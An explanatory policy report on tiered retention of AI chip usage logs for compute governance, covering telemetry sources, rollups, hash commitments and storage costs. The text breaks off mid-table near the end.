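# How long to keep AI chip usage logs at each level of detail

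## What AI chips can record, and what tiered retention proposes

AI chips can record how much computation they perform and when they perform it. Tiered retention would keep coarse totals of this activity for years and detailed histories for weeks or months. Choosing these periods is hard because questions about a chip's past tend to come late. Suppose a regulator hears that a company trained a large AI model without reporting it and finished a year ago. With a second-by-second history of the company's chips, the regulator can try to work out when the job began, how many chips ran it together and whether the activity looked like training. If only a running total for each chip survives, the regulator can check how much those chips computed, but little else. Without any records, the regulator has to rely on the company's own account.

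The company in this example is the operator, meaning the company or state body that runs the chips and whose use of them is in question. The regulator is the investigator, a role an auditor or treaty inspector could also fill. Much of the literature uses the term "verifier" instead.

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), especially NVIDIA's. A training run is the sustained computation, usually on many chips at once, that produces or updates a model. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

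Some AI rules depend on that number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that, under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer takes on extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. As an illustration, using round numbers assumed for this report, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would together reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

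The threshold limits a total that builds up over weeks. An inspector visiting the data centre for an afternoon can see that the chips are busy but learns almost nothing about that total, so a rule of this kind needs usage records. Existing rules mostly lack them. Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the United States (where the relevant executive order lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025) all relied on figures that companies reported about themselves, and that none had set up an independent technical check.

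### Where usage records come from

Usage records can come from the chip itself, a cloud provider's accounts, or an electricity meter outside the machine. These sources differ greatly in how ready they are for use.

NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used for training, has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and the data that moves between chips. Engineers added these counters for debugging, and anyone who can use the firmware interfaces can access them. Ansari considers them the cheapest way to meter usage but also the weakest against an operator who tries to cheat, and would use them only for domestic regulation of cooperative providers.

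Usage counters that an investigator could trust without the operator's cooperation are still only proposals. One design by James Petrie scatters small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Every block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. FlexHEG, a later design by Petrie and colleagues, instead puts one "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. The enclosed processor is easier to harden than the scattered blocks, which have no single protective boundary, but it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has yet worked out how much it would slow the chip.

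Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four grades, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Even on the optimistic figure, an investigator could not count on trusted on-chip totals for most chips until some time after 2030.

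Cloud providers are much further along because they have to bill customers. A company that rents chips by the hour knows which customer had which chips and for how long. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers should become formal record keepers for AI regulation, and note that they already collect most of the necessary data for billing, marketing, service optimisation and legal compliance. They define record keeping narrowly, as the selective collection of high-level information about infrastructure use, and include forensics after an incident among its purposes. They think this non-confidential data is probably enough to estimate how much computation a job used and to classify broad types of work. It cannot establish finer details, such as what data went into a model, without access to the customer's code and data.

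Ansari grades these billing and job records as deployable now, but each provider sees only its own machines. A customer who splits a training run between two providers therefore appears as two smaller customers, and an operator that owns its chips may have no outside provider. Heim and colleagues try to address the second problem by counting companies that supply their own computing power, such as Meta, as compute providers with the same duties. Those companies would still be keeping the records on their own conduct.

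Electricity meters sit outside the computer, so tampering with the chip's software does not affect them. Large sites already have them, and ordinary meters are designed to keep a running total. Training draws heavy power for long stretches. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used roughly 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. But a climate simulation or a financial model can draw power in much the same way. Ansari accepts that power monitoring can be deployed today, but only for coarse detection, and notes that no published study gives its rate of false alarms. Without that rate, it is hard to know how much weight a regulator should give a suspicious power curve.

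### Telemetry from chips already in use

Some operators already send detailed telemetry from their chips to an outside company. Telemetry is what a chip or meter reports about its own activity, such as power draw, utilisation and memory use. The main current case is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a service for managing large numbers of GPUs. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine to collect readings and stream them to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. NVIDIA says that the agent is read-only, so it cannot change the machine's setup, and that its source code is open to inspection.

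NVIDIA publishes a full list of what the agent collects. Some items describe the machine: GPU serial numbers, software versions, network addresses, and the time of the last restart. The rest is recurring telemetry, which includes each GPU's power in watts, temperature, memory in use, bytes sent and received over NVLink (the fast connection between GPUs), and the share of clock cycles in which its tensor cores are active. Tensor cores are the circuits that do the matrix multiplication central to modern AI, so their activity is about the closest measure of AI work on the list.

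It does not include a count of FLOP, so an investigator would have to estimate one, for instance by multiplying the tensor cores' active share by the chip's peak speed and the time elapsed. It also has no lifetime total of computation. The closest measure is a counter of energy consumed, which restarts whenever the GPU's driver is reloaded. To get an energy total covering years, somebody would have to save the counter's value before each reload and add the values together.

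The agent sends readings once a minute by default, and the operator can choose any interval from one second to 24 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration* page. The default output is therefore already a fine-grained log, meaning a usage history in steps of about a minute or less. The machine keeps its copy for 24 hours unless the operator changes the setting. NVIDIA's cloud service keeps its copy for 365 days by default, according to NVIDIA's *Settings* page, and the customer can choose a different period.

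That default bears directly on the regulator's problem. A training run that ended a year ago has just passed out of the record, and its early weeks disappeared before that, unless the operator downloaded a copy in the meantime. The settings page offers one period for all the data. There is no second, longer period for totals, so the record goes from full to empty with nothing in between. (The page leaves open whether readings keep their one-minute detail for the whole year.)

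NVIDIA hosts the data, and the customer reads it through a dashboard. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes how a user can view telemetry by selecting a single machine, a group of metrics and a time range. An investigator would want to run roughly the same query, though the intended user is an engineer looking for a fault. Customers can also choose to share their data with their cloud provider for support, according to NVIDIA's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* page.

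In December 2025 NVIDIA described its Fleet Intelligence service as optional. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies whose business is renting out GPUs. The stated aim is to combat smuggling by letting customers prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA has not given a start date, listed the GPU generations covered, or said whether the agency will receive data beyond the audits. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that one hardware seller with customers in Malaysia would adopt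 the tool if it helped them win approval for GPUs.

Fleet Intelligence shows that minute-by-minute telemetry from a large fleet, held for a year by a company other than the operator, is ordinary engineering. But it was not designed to withstand an operator who wants to hide something. Checking identity and location doesn't require the usage readings, and the agent can be set not to send them. One of NVIDIA's sample configurations switches off the profiling component, which probably supplies the tensor-core figures. NVIDIA will also issue a digitally signed report on request, according to its *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, but the signature covers an inventory of machines, not a history of what they computed.

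### The tiered schedule

A tiered scheme would replace the single cut-off with several. Each retention tier sets how long to keep records at one level of detail. The middle tier groups readings into time bins, fixed intervals such as an hour or a day, and sums or averages each bin into one entry. The bottom tier keeps only a cumulative total of the computation a chip has performed, with no record of when within the period it happened.

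| Retention tier | What one entry holds | Kept for | What remains a year after a run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-by-second readings | One chip's power, utilisation and similar readings for one second | Weeks | Nothing |
| Hourly or daily time bins | One chip's activity, summed or averaged over the hour or day | Months | Something, if the period is longer than twelve months |
| Cumulative totals | All the computation one chip has performed so far | Years | The total |

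The periods are illustrative, and no law or standard sets them for AI chips. Detailed records are more useful to an investigator than coarse ones, which is a reason to keep them longer, but they also take up more storage and expose more about the operator and its customers.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for the whole scheme. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the closest thing to a survey of the treaty literature, sorts the policies in eight proposed international AI agreements into 34 categories. Five of the eight proposals include some form of compute usage reporting, but none of the categories concerns how long to keep the reports. Each category covers many specific measures, so one proposal could still contain a retention rule, but the field clearly hasn't debated one.

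The parts of tiered retention exist separately. The bottom tier has the most support. Petrie's shrinking allowance is a cumulative total that counts down instead of up. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Compulsory retention periods have a precedent in telecommunications, where some governments require providers to keep records of customer activity for a set time. Other designs for checking training runs rely on weight snapshots, which are copies of part of a model's numerical parameters taken from a chip's memory at one moment, so they need less of a continuous history.

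Tiered retention comes from ordinary data-centre software. VMware built it into Bitfusion, a product for sharing GPUs between machines. Bitfusion keeps detailed usage data for 45 days by default and summary data for 180 days, and an administrator can keep the summaries for up to 1,000 days or indefinitely. VMware says it keeps summaries longer because they need less disk space. Oracle's storage systems allow separate retention periods, of up to two years each, for per-second, per-minute and per-hour data. Oracle's example keeps them for a day, a week and a month respectively.

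Each product also has a small feature that would matter much more to an investigator than to a system administrator. In Bitfusion, a change to the retention period applies only to data stored afterwards, so an operator under suspicion could not erase the existing history by shortening the period. Oracle's software records every change of retention policy in an audit log.

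## How detailed logs are reduced to totals that can still be trusted

A program first reads a measurement from the chip, for example its power draw, and notes the time. It puts the reading into a time bin, such as the minute from 14:05 to 14:06, and writes one entry for that minute. A rollup later merges 60 of these entries into one for the hour, and 24 hourly entries into one for the day. The program then adds the day's figure to the chip's cumulative total. It should delete the detail only after these steps, because it cannot rebuild the detail from the total.

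How the program calculates a total depends on what the chip reports. If the chip reports power, the program multiplies each reading by the time it covers, so 700 watts over a minute is 42,000 joules. This is an estimate, since the chip may have drawn more or less power between readings. If the chip keeps a running count of energy or FLOP, the program subtracts the previous reading from the new one. A counter is the better basis for a total because it includes everything between readings, as long as it doesn't restart.

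### Which statistics survive a rollup

Sums, counts, minima and maxima stay exact when shorter periods are combined into longer ones. For example, a day's sum is the total of its 24 hourly sums, and its maximum is the largest of the hourly maxima. CloudWatch, the monitoring service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), accepts these four numbers as a precomputed summary of a set of readings, according to AWS's *StatisticSet* page.

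Averages need more care because averaging them again can give the wrong figure. Suppose one hour has 60 readings that average 700 watts, and the next hour, because of a fault, has only six, which average 100 watts. The average of the two averages is 400 watts, but the 66 readings average about 645 watts. A program can always work out the right figure if it keeps the sum and count of each hour's readings instead of only their average.

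Histograms can also be combined. A histogram counts how many readings fell into each of several ranges, such as 0–100 watts and 100–200 watts. If the histograms for two hours use the same ranges, adding their counts range by range gives the exact histogram for both hours together.

An overall median, or any other percentile, cannot generally be calculated from hourly ones. Suppose the readings are 10, 10 and 90 in one hour and 20, 80 and 90 in the next. The hourly medians are 10 and 80, and the median of all six readings is 50. If the readings were instead 0, 10 and 10, then 80, 80 and 80, the hourly medians would be the same but the overall median would be 45. CloudWatch needs the raw readings to calculate percentiles, according to AWS's *GetMetricStatistics* page, unless the summary covers a single reading or its minimum equals its maximum. A histogram can narrow the median to one of its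 ranges, which may be close enough.

To keep a cluster's peak power, the program has to add up the chips' power at each moment before taking the maximum. Adding up each chip's own peak can give too high a figure, because the chips may have peaked at different times.

Correlations between chips disappear in the same way. Suppose two chips are each busy for 30 seconds of every minute. They might be busy at the same moments, as chips sharing a job often are, or they might take turns, but each chip's one-minute average is 50% either way. The program could save the correlation by multiplying the two chips' readings second by second and keeping the sum of the products, along with each chip's own sum and sum of squares. All of these can be added exactly from bin to bin. But somebody has to decide to keep them while the detailed readings still exist, and covering every pair among 10,000 chips would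 take about 50 million sums of products.

Deleting logs also prevents anyone from analyzing them with methods developed later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests periodically updating the software that classifies workloads and rerunning it on old logs, so that people who cheat risk being caught later. This deterrent works only while the logs are kept.

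### Schedules already in use

Several widely used monitoring systems store older data in less detail, as the VMware and Oracle products do. They include CloudWatch, Google Cloud Monitoring and Thanos, an open-source program that adds long-term storage to the monitoring system Prometheus. RRDtool, an older program, uses a "round-robin" database, where each archive has a fixed number of slots and new entries overwrite the oldest. The schedules below come from AWS, Google Cloud's *Cloud Monitoring quotas and limits*, Thanos' *Compactor* page and RRDtool's *rrdcreate* manual.

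| System | Finest detail | Coarser bins | End of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch | Under a minute, for 3 hours | 1 minute until day 15, 5 minutes until day 63, then 1 hour | 455 days |
| Google Cloud Monitoring, custom and many machine metrics | Original rate, for 6 weeks | 10 minutes | 24 months |
| Google Cloud Monitoring, Prometheus metrics | Original rate, for 1 week | 1 minute for the next 5 weeks, then 10 minutes | 24 months |
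| Thanos | Original rate | 5 minutes, created after 40 hours; 1 hour, created after 10 days | None by default |
| RRDtool, an example for power readings | 1 second, for 10 days | 1 minute for 90 days, 1 hour for 18 months, 1 day for 10 years | 10 years |

A year after a training run ended, a regulator would find hourly entries for it in CloudWatch and ten-minute entries in Google's system. RRDtool's example, which is for power readings, comes closest to the tiered scheme. None of the schedules ends in a cumulative total kept longer than everything else, so the scheme's bottom tier would be an addition. The addition would be small, since a program could add each day's sum to a running total before the daily entries expire.

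These companies designed their systems for engineers. Google Cloud says it reduces detail after six weeks so that charts covering long periods load quickly. The Thanos developers recommend keeping raw data as long as the coarser bins so that a user can zoom in on a single day a year ago, which an investigator would often want to do too.

Default schedules also change. Red Hat's cluster management software used to keep raw data for 30 days, five-minute bins for 180 days and hourly bins indefinitely. Red Hat later set all three defaults to 365 days. Customers who had never chosen their own periods would no longer keep hourly data indefinitely after upgrading. A rule that relied on a product's defaults could lose its long-term records in the same way.

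The rollup also has to finish before the detailed readings are deleted. RRDtool computes its coarse bins as the readings arrive, so the bins exist before anything overwrites the detail. Thanos computes them later, in batches, and a badly chosen setting can delete the raw data first. Red Hat's *Add validation on Thanos compactor of retention flags* describes an outage in which engineers had set the raw retention period too short, and the software deleted readings before it had reduced them. If the rollup keeps failing, however, Thanos never reaches the deletion step, and all the data stays.

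### Hashes, chains and trees

A correct rollup doesn't help an investigator much if the operator can rewrite the result later. The usual protection is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so it can serve as a file's fingerprint.

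The file must be identical down to the last byte for its hash to match. "700" and "700.0" are the same power reading but have different hashes. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026), which links published GPU benchmark results to the measurements behind them, fixes the field order, spacing and decimal format so that two people with the same data always compute the same hash. A usage log would need a similar standard.

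To make a commitment, the operator hashes a record and gives the hash to somebody else, keeping the record private. If the operator produces the record later, the recipient hashes it and checks that the two hashes match. A plain hash would not hide a single reading, because a power draw between 0 and 700 watts has only 701 possible whole-number values, and anyone with the hash could hash all of them to find the match. The operator therefore appends a long random number to each reading before hashing it, and reveals that number only when it reveals the reading.

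A hash chain protects the order of a whole series of records. Tuesday's record includes Monday's hash, Wednesday's includes Tuesday's, and so on. If the operator changes Monday's record, Monday's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A plain chain becomes hard to search as it grows. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* proposes a structure for maintaining and searching very long logs, in which the important entry may be years and billions of entries back.

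A Merkle tree solves the same problem by hashing in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records. The software hashes each record, hashes the four results in pairs, and then hashes the two remaining results together. The final hash, called the root or tree head, depends on every record below it. To show that one record belongs to the tree, the operator supplies the record and the neighbouring hash at each level. A tree of one day's second-by-second readings has 86,400 entries but needs only 17 levels, so a proof for one reading contains 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

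### A worked example with four readings

The tree can store sums as well as hashes. The example below uses invented readings and a toy hash, which is the remainder when the numbers are written side by side as one number and divided by 97. Readers can check it with a calculator, but a real system would use SHA-256 because the toy hash is trivial to forge.

One chip reports its computation four times in a day, in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP. For each report, the operator joins the period number (1 to 4), the reading and a two-digit random number, then applies the toy hash to the result.

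| Period | Reading | Random number | Joined | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Midnight to 06:00 | 8 | 75 | 1875 | 32 |
| 2. 06:00 to noon | 7 | 40 | 2740 | 24 |
| 3. Noon to 18:00 | 3 | 86 | 3386 | 88 |
| 4. 18:00 to midnight | 8 | 17 | 4817 | 64 |

Next the operator combines the entries in pairs. For the morning, it joins each hash with its reading (32 and 08, then 24 and 07) to get 32082407, which leaves a remainder of 45. The morning's sum is 8 + 7 = 15. For the afternoon and evening, it joins 88, 03, 64 and 08 to get 88036408, which leaves a remainder of 81. Their sum is 3 + 8 = 11.

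Finally it joins the two halves, 45 with sum 15 and 81 with sum 11, into 45158111. The remainder is 52, and the day's sum is 26, or 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The operator deposits "root 52, sum 26" with the investigator.

To check later that the low reading in period 3 belongs to that sum, the investigator needs four things from the operator: the reading (3), its random number (86), the evening's entry (hash 64, reading 8) and the morning's entry (hash 45, sum 15). The investigator recomputes the reading's hash, 88, and combines it with the evening's entry to get hash 81 and sum 11. Adding the morning's entry gives hash 52 and sum 26, which match the deposit. The investigator learns the evening reading and the morning's sum, but not the two individual morning readings. In a full-size tree, a proof for one second would also reveal the sums of neighbouring stretches of time.

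If the operator had changed the reading from 3 to 2, the investigator would have got a root of 72 and a sum of 25, and neither would have matched.

This check covers only the additions on the path from the chosen reading to the root. If the operator had written a morning sum of 15 over readings that added up to 20, a check of period 1 or 2 would reveal the error, but a check of period 3 would not. The investigator should therefore recompute the whole sum, or check readings chosen at random, before the operator deletes the detail. The investigator should also reject any negative figure, because a reading of −5 anywhere in the tree would lower the total.

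### What the commitment is worth after deletion

Once the four readings are gone, nobody can recover them from the root, because a hash cannot be reversed and the random numbers prevent guessing. The commitment is useful only if a copy of the readings has survived, perhaps in a backup or with a former engineer. The investigator can rebuild the tree from the copy and compare roots. A match shows that the copy is the record the operator committed to, and that it existed by the date of the deposit. If only part of the log survives, the investigator also needs the random numbers and neighbouring hashes for that part, so anyone archiving a sample should archive those with it.

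The upper part of the tree can serve as the next retention tier. If the operator in the example deletes the readings but keeps the two half-day entries, the investigator can still join them and get 52. In a real log, each hour's readings could sit under one branch. The hourly bins kept after deletion would then be bound to the root that the operator deposited on the day, so the operator could not shift recorded computation from one hour to another a year later. Somebody would still need to have checked that the hourly sums matched the per-second readings before those readings were deleted.

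Each summary figure in Alpay and Başaran's benchmark archive is recorded with the hashes of its source measurements and the function that produced it. An auditor with the archive can recompute every figure offline, including medians and rank correlations. If the measurements are deleted, the auditor can still tell that nobody has altered the summary, but cannot check that it was right.

The deposit also exposes early deletion. If the rule requires 60 days of detail and the operator cannot produce the records for day 20, the root shows that the operator had committed to a record for that day. A missing deposit is visible at once. The deletion software should wait for a receipt from whoever holds the deposits before it deletes anything. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule in a system that protects users' data,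 where software releases data to outsiders only after a separate log confirms that it recorded the release. This added 0.44% to the time an AI agent took on a set of test tasks, and daily deposits would be far less frequent than those releases.

Someone other than the operator has to hold the deposits, or the operator could rewrite both the log and its hashes. One option is a transparency log, a list that anyone can inspect and that grows only at the end. Shiina and colleagues point out that the party running such a log can still attack it in two ways. In a split view, that party shows one history to the regulator and another to a treaty partner. In a rollback, it presents an old version of the log that leaves out recent entries. Readers can defend themselves by comparing what they see or by relying on independent witnesses. Shiina and colleagues instead run the log inside protected hardware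 that the operator cannot alter, so readers have to trust the hardware's maker.

Logging capacity is unlikely to be an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* reports more than 1,750 log entries a second with a tree-based design, and ten thousand chips that each report once a minute produce only about 167. The design protects entries made before the party keeping the log turns dishonest, and it assumes that the sources of those entries can be trusted. An operator that decides in June to hide a training run from March is too late to change the March records, but one that planned to cheat from the start could have logged false readings.

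### Errors that go into the total

Totals can be wrong even when nobody is dishonest, most commonly because a counter restarts. RRDtool treats any drop in a counter as a sign that it reached its maximum and began again from zero. Suppose a 32-bit counter stands at 3 billion when the driver reloads, and reads 500 at the next check. RRDtool calculates the increase as if the counter had run up to its limit of about 4.29 billion and started over, so it adds nearly 1.3 billion units that never occurred. RRDtool has a setting that marks such an interval as unknown instead, which removes the false surge but leaves a gap. With either method, the chip's activity between the last reading and the restart is missing.

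Petrie and Aarne's FLOP-counting design avoids confusion over restarts by giving each chip a new session number every time it powers on. The counter starts at zero each session, and the log records each session's count separately. A restart appears as a new line in the log, and the chip's lifetime total is the sum of the final counts from all sessions.

Petrie and Aarne's design also deals with double counting when chips exchange data. If one chip does 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to a second, which does another 1,000 and sends it back, a simple running tally could reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. In their design, each chip passes on the whole list of sessions and their counts. The receiver keeps the highest count for each session and adds up the counts only at the end.

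Missing readings are harder, because software tends to hide them. In RRDtool's power example, an hourly average counts as known even if up to half the hour is unknown. Say a chip draws 700 watts for 29 minutes with no readings, and 100 watts for the remaining 31. The true average is 390 watts, but the stored one is 100. Short gaps disappear, since the same example lets one reading stand for up to five minutes. This is convenient for an engineer watching a trend, but an operator with something to hide could exploit it every hour. If each bin also stores its number of readings, an investigator can see the gap and work out the worst case. At the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second used earlier, a chip could do at most 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a missing hour.

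A wrong clock puts activity in the wrong bin. If it runs ten minutes slow, work done just after midnight counts towards the day before. The cumulative total stays correct, but start times are wrong and chips that worked in sync no longer appear synchronized. An operator might also set clocks back on purpose, to place a run before a rule took effect. Daily deposits make that difficult, because the recipient dates each root using its own clock. The investigator could also publish a random number each morning and require that day's record to include it, to stop an operator from preparing records in advance.

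Totals can be wrong even when they are computed honestly. Alpay and Başaran cite studies of large fleets in which roughly one processor core in a thousand made arithmetic errors without reporting them. Recomputing the totals on a second machine before deleting the detailed logs would catch most of these errors and take little computing.

False readings are the most serious problem, because hashing cannot detect them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) stresses that software under the operator's control reads the telemetry of today's GPUs. That software could invent figures, or replay a recording of permitted work while the chip does something else. The false log would still have valid hashes and a consistent sum.

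One remedy is a second instrument that belongs to the investigator. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and identified the type of work from the signal. Such a probe needs physical access, protection against tampering, and probably a continuous presence on site. Theirs also could not have checked total energy use, because it responds only to changes in current faster than 34 cycles a second and so misses the steady draw that makes up most of the energy.

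*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a few standard electricity meters may cover a whole data centre, but precise figures for single chips may require thousands of extra devices, one between each chip and its power supply. It adds that estimating operations from electricity use requires knowing how efficient the chips are. If the chips' reported energy adds up to much less than the building's meter shows, after subtracting what cooling and other equipment use, some readings are missing or false. This check is coarse, so a small hidden run could still fit within the uncertainty.

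The other remedy is to have the chip's own hardware sign each reading with a secret key. The signature can be trusted only if the key stays secret. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), FlexHEG's enclosure would wipe the key when it detects tampering, so an attacker who breaks in could no longer sign anything.

### Proving that the detail is gone

An operator's customers may want assurance that nobody still holds the detailed log after its retention period ends. A matching hash proves that a copy exists, but no equivalent test can prove that every copy is gone. Copies can survive in backups, exported files and the investigator's downloads.

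Ordinary software doesn't delete promptly either. Thanos marks a block of data for deletion only after the newest reading in it has passed its retention period, and removes the block later. Blocks can span two weeks, so the oldest readings may outlast the limit by about that long. A legal deadline would have to allow for this delay or require shorter blocks.

Encryption could partly solve this. A protected processor on the chip could encrypt the detailed log as it is written, using a key that never leaves the enclosure. Erasing the key at the end of the retention period would make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, wherever it was stored. Petrie and Aarne already want their processor to have enough memory for months of logs and to keep them locally, somewhat like an aircraft's black box, until they are needed to investigate an incident. But erasing the key would not affect any readable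 copy an investigator had kept from an inquiry, or any readings the operator had taken with its own meter from the beginning.

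## How much storage each level of detail needs

VMware's reason for keeping summaries longer, that they need less disk space, carries over to AI chips only if their detailed logs are large enough to be a burden. Five numbers determine the size of a log:

volume = chips × signals × readings per second × bytes per reading × seconds kept

In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips, software reads nine signals, or kinds of measurement, from each chip once a second. The signals are how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data rates to and from the host computer. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these signals to tell training from other work and found that reading them did not measurably slow the chip.

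The fleet produces 900,000 readings a second, or about 28 trillion a year. If software stores each reading uncompressed, with 8 bytes for the time and 8 for the value, a year's log takes about 454 terabytes (TB, or trillion bytes). Sixteen 30 TB hard drives could hold it. All volumes for this fleet are calculated from the formula, not measured.

### How compression shrinks a log

Storing 16 bytes per reading wastes space because consecutive readings are usually similar. Facebook's monitoring database, Gorilla, used this similarity to compress readings from 16 bytes to an average of 1.37 without losing any information (Pelkonen, Franklin and colleagues, *Gorilla*, 2015). Facebook was then collecting about 12 million readings a second, 13 times as many as the example fleet produces.

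Gorilla compresses times and values separately. For each time, it stores only the change in the interval between readings. If readings arrive exactly once a second, the change is always zero, and a zero takes a single bit. About 96% of the times in Facebook's data shrank to one bit. For each value, Gorilla compares the 64 bits of the new number with those of the previous one. If they are identical, as they were for about 51% of values, it stores one bit. Otherwise it stores the stretch of bits that changed and, where necessary, the position where that stretch begins.

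If a chip stays at 60 degrees for an hour, its compressed temperature log needs about two bits per second, so the 3,600 readings take roughly 900 bytes instead of 57,600. Power draw during training varies much more and would compress less well.

At 1.37 bytes a reading, the example fleet's log shrinks from 454 TB a year to about 39 TB. That may be slightly optimistic, because Pelkonen and colleagues also published a breakdown of 1.6 million sampled values that works out at about two bytes a reading, including timestamps. At that size, the log would take about 60 TB a year.

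### What large machines produce

Data from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,756 GPUs in 4,626 machines, provides a good check on these estimates. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) reports on about 100 power and temperature signals recorded from every machine, once a second, for all of 2020. That is 460,000 readings a second, about half the example fleet's rate. At 16 bytes each, the year's readings would have taken about 233 TB. The compressed files took 8.5 TB, or roughly 0.6 bytes a reading, which is less than with Gorilla. At that size per reading, the example fleet would need only 17 TB a year.

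Frontier, Summit's successor, produces about 537 gigabytes (GB) of power and temperature data a day before compression, according to *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics* (Shin, Osborne and colleagues). That is about 196 TB a year, the same order of magnitude as the example fleet's 454 TB. The whole computing centre collects 4.2 to 4.5 TB a day, but most of it describes the file storage system, not the processors.

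The starting format greatly affects how much storage logs need, as data from the Italian supercomputer Marconi100 show. In *M100 ExaData*, Borghesi, Di Santi and colleagues (2023) published 934 days of readings from more than 980 machines. The data took 49.9 TB uncompressed, but the published files total about 430 GB, less than a hundredth of that. The team stored each column of data together, so that similar values sat side by side, and then compressed it. They also dropped fractions of a second from all times, because these reflected collection delays and carried no useful information.

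According to its page, the *M100 dataset* also has a coarser version, in which each row gives the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each signal over 15 minutes. This version takes up 24.8 GB, about a seventeenth the size of the detailed files. Some of that saving comes from leaving signals out, because the coarser version covers only the sensors that each machine's management controller reads.

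Published data volumes are rarer for AI clusters. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs during the training of a 102-billion-parameter language model. The monitoring software read 751 metrics every 30 seconds, and the analysis covers 55 days. Even if every metric had a separate value for every GPU, the total would be about 60 billion readings, or 82 GB at Gorilla's rate, which would fit on a laptop.

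Tracing what a GPU does between one second and the next produces much more data. A GPU runs a stream of small programs called kernels, which might each multiply two matrices or add up a list. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that records the name, start time and duration of every kernel on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. Each minute, each GPU runs 10,000 to 100,000 kernels, and the cluster as a whole produces 6 to 60 GB of raw traces. A year of continuous running would produce 3 to 32 petabytes (PB; 1 PB is 1,000 TB).

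Tencent's system also groups similar kernels and stores statistics about each group. This reduces the data for one GPU and one training step from 10 megabytes (MB) to 2.7 kilobytes, a factor of about 3,700. At that ratio, a year of summaries for the cluster would take 1 to 9 TB. Unlike Gorilla's compression, this permanently loses detail, but Tencent also sends the complete traces to cheaper storage so engineers can check them when a summary looks odd.

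Collecting data can be harder than storing it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on about 6,000 GPUs while tracking statistics about the model itself, such as the size of its updates. Combining these figures across the cluster took about 15 seconds per training step, so the engineers did it only once every 100 steps and lost most of the detail about how the figures changed over time. A redesigned system cut the delay to about one second, which let them measure every ten steps. An investigator who wanted such figures would face the same problem, but chip counters avoid it because training doesn't have to pause while they are combined.

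### Coarse totals and raw waveforms

Hourly time bins make a log much smaller, but short bins save much less space. An hourly bin with a time, sum, count, minimum and maximum takes 40 bytes per signal, and the example fleet would fill about 315 GB a year without compression. A ten-second bin replaces ten values with four, so the values take up only 60% less space.

Storing one cumulative total per chip per day takes 1.6 MB a day for the entire fleet. Ten years of these totals would take less than 6 GB, which fits on an inexpensive memory stick.

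The electrical waveform, the rapid rise and fall of the current a chip draws, is at the other extreme. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled it ten million times a second. At that rate, if each sample takes 2 bytes, the example fleet would produce 2 TB every second. In under four minutes, it would exceed the 454 TB needed for a year of uncompressed counters.

An investigator wouldn't need all of this. Gargiulo and Kulp found that reducing the sampling rate 256-fold loses little accuracy, because most of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second. The fleet would still produce 246 PB a year at that rate, but their method needs only five seconds of recording at a time. Keeping one five-second window per chip per hour at the reduced rate would take about 342 TB a year, less than the uncompressed counters.

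### What storage costs

The table below assumes that a terabyte costs $25 a month in ordinary cloud storage and $1 a month in an archive. These round figures are close to large cloud providers' list prices in recent years. Retrieving a file from an archive can take hours, but an investigator looking into a year-old training run could easily wait that long.

| Records for 100,000 chips | Volume of one year's records | Yearly cost, ordinary storage | Yearly cost, archive |
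|---|---|---|---|
| One cumulative total per chip per day | 0.6 GB | Under $1 | Under $1 |
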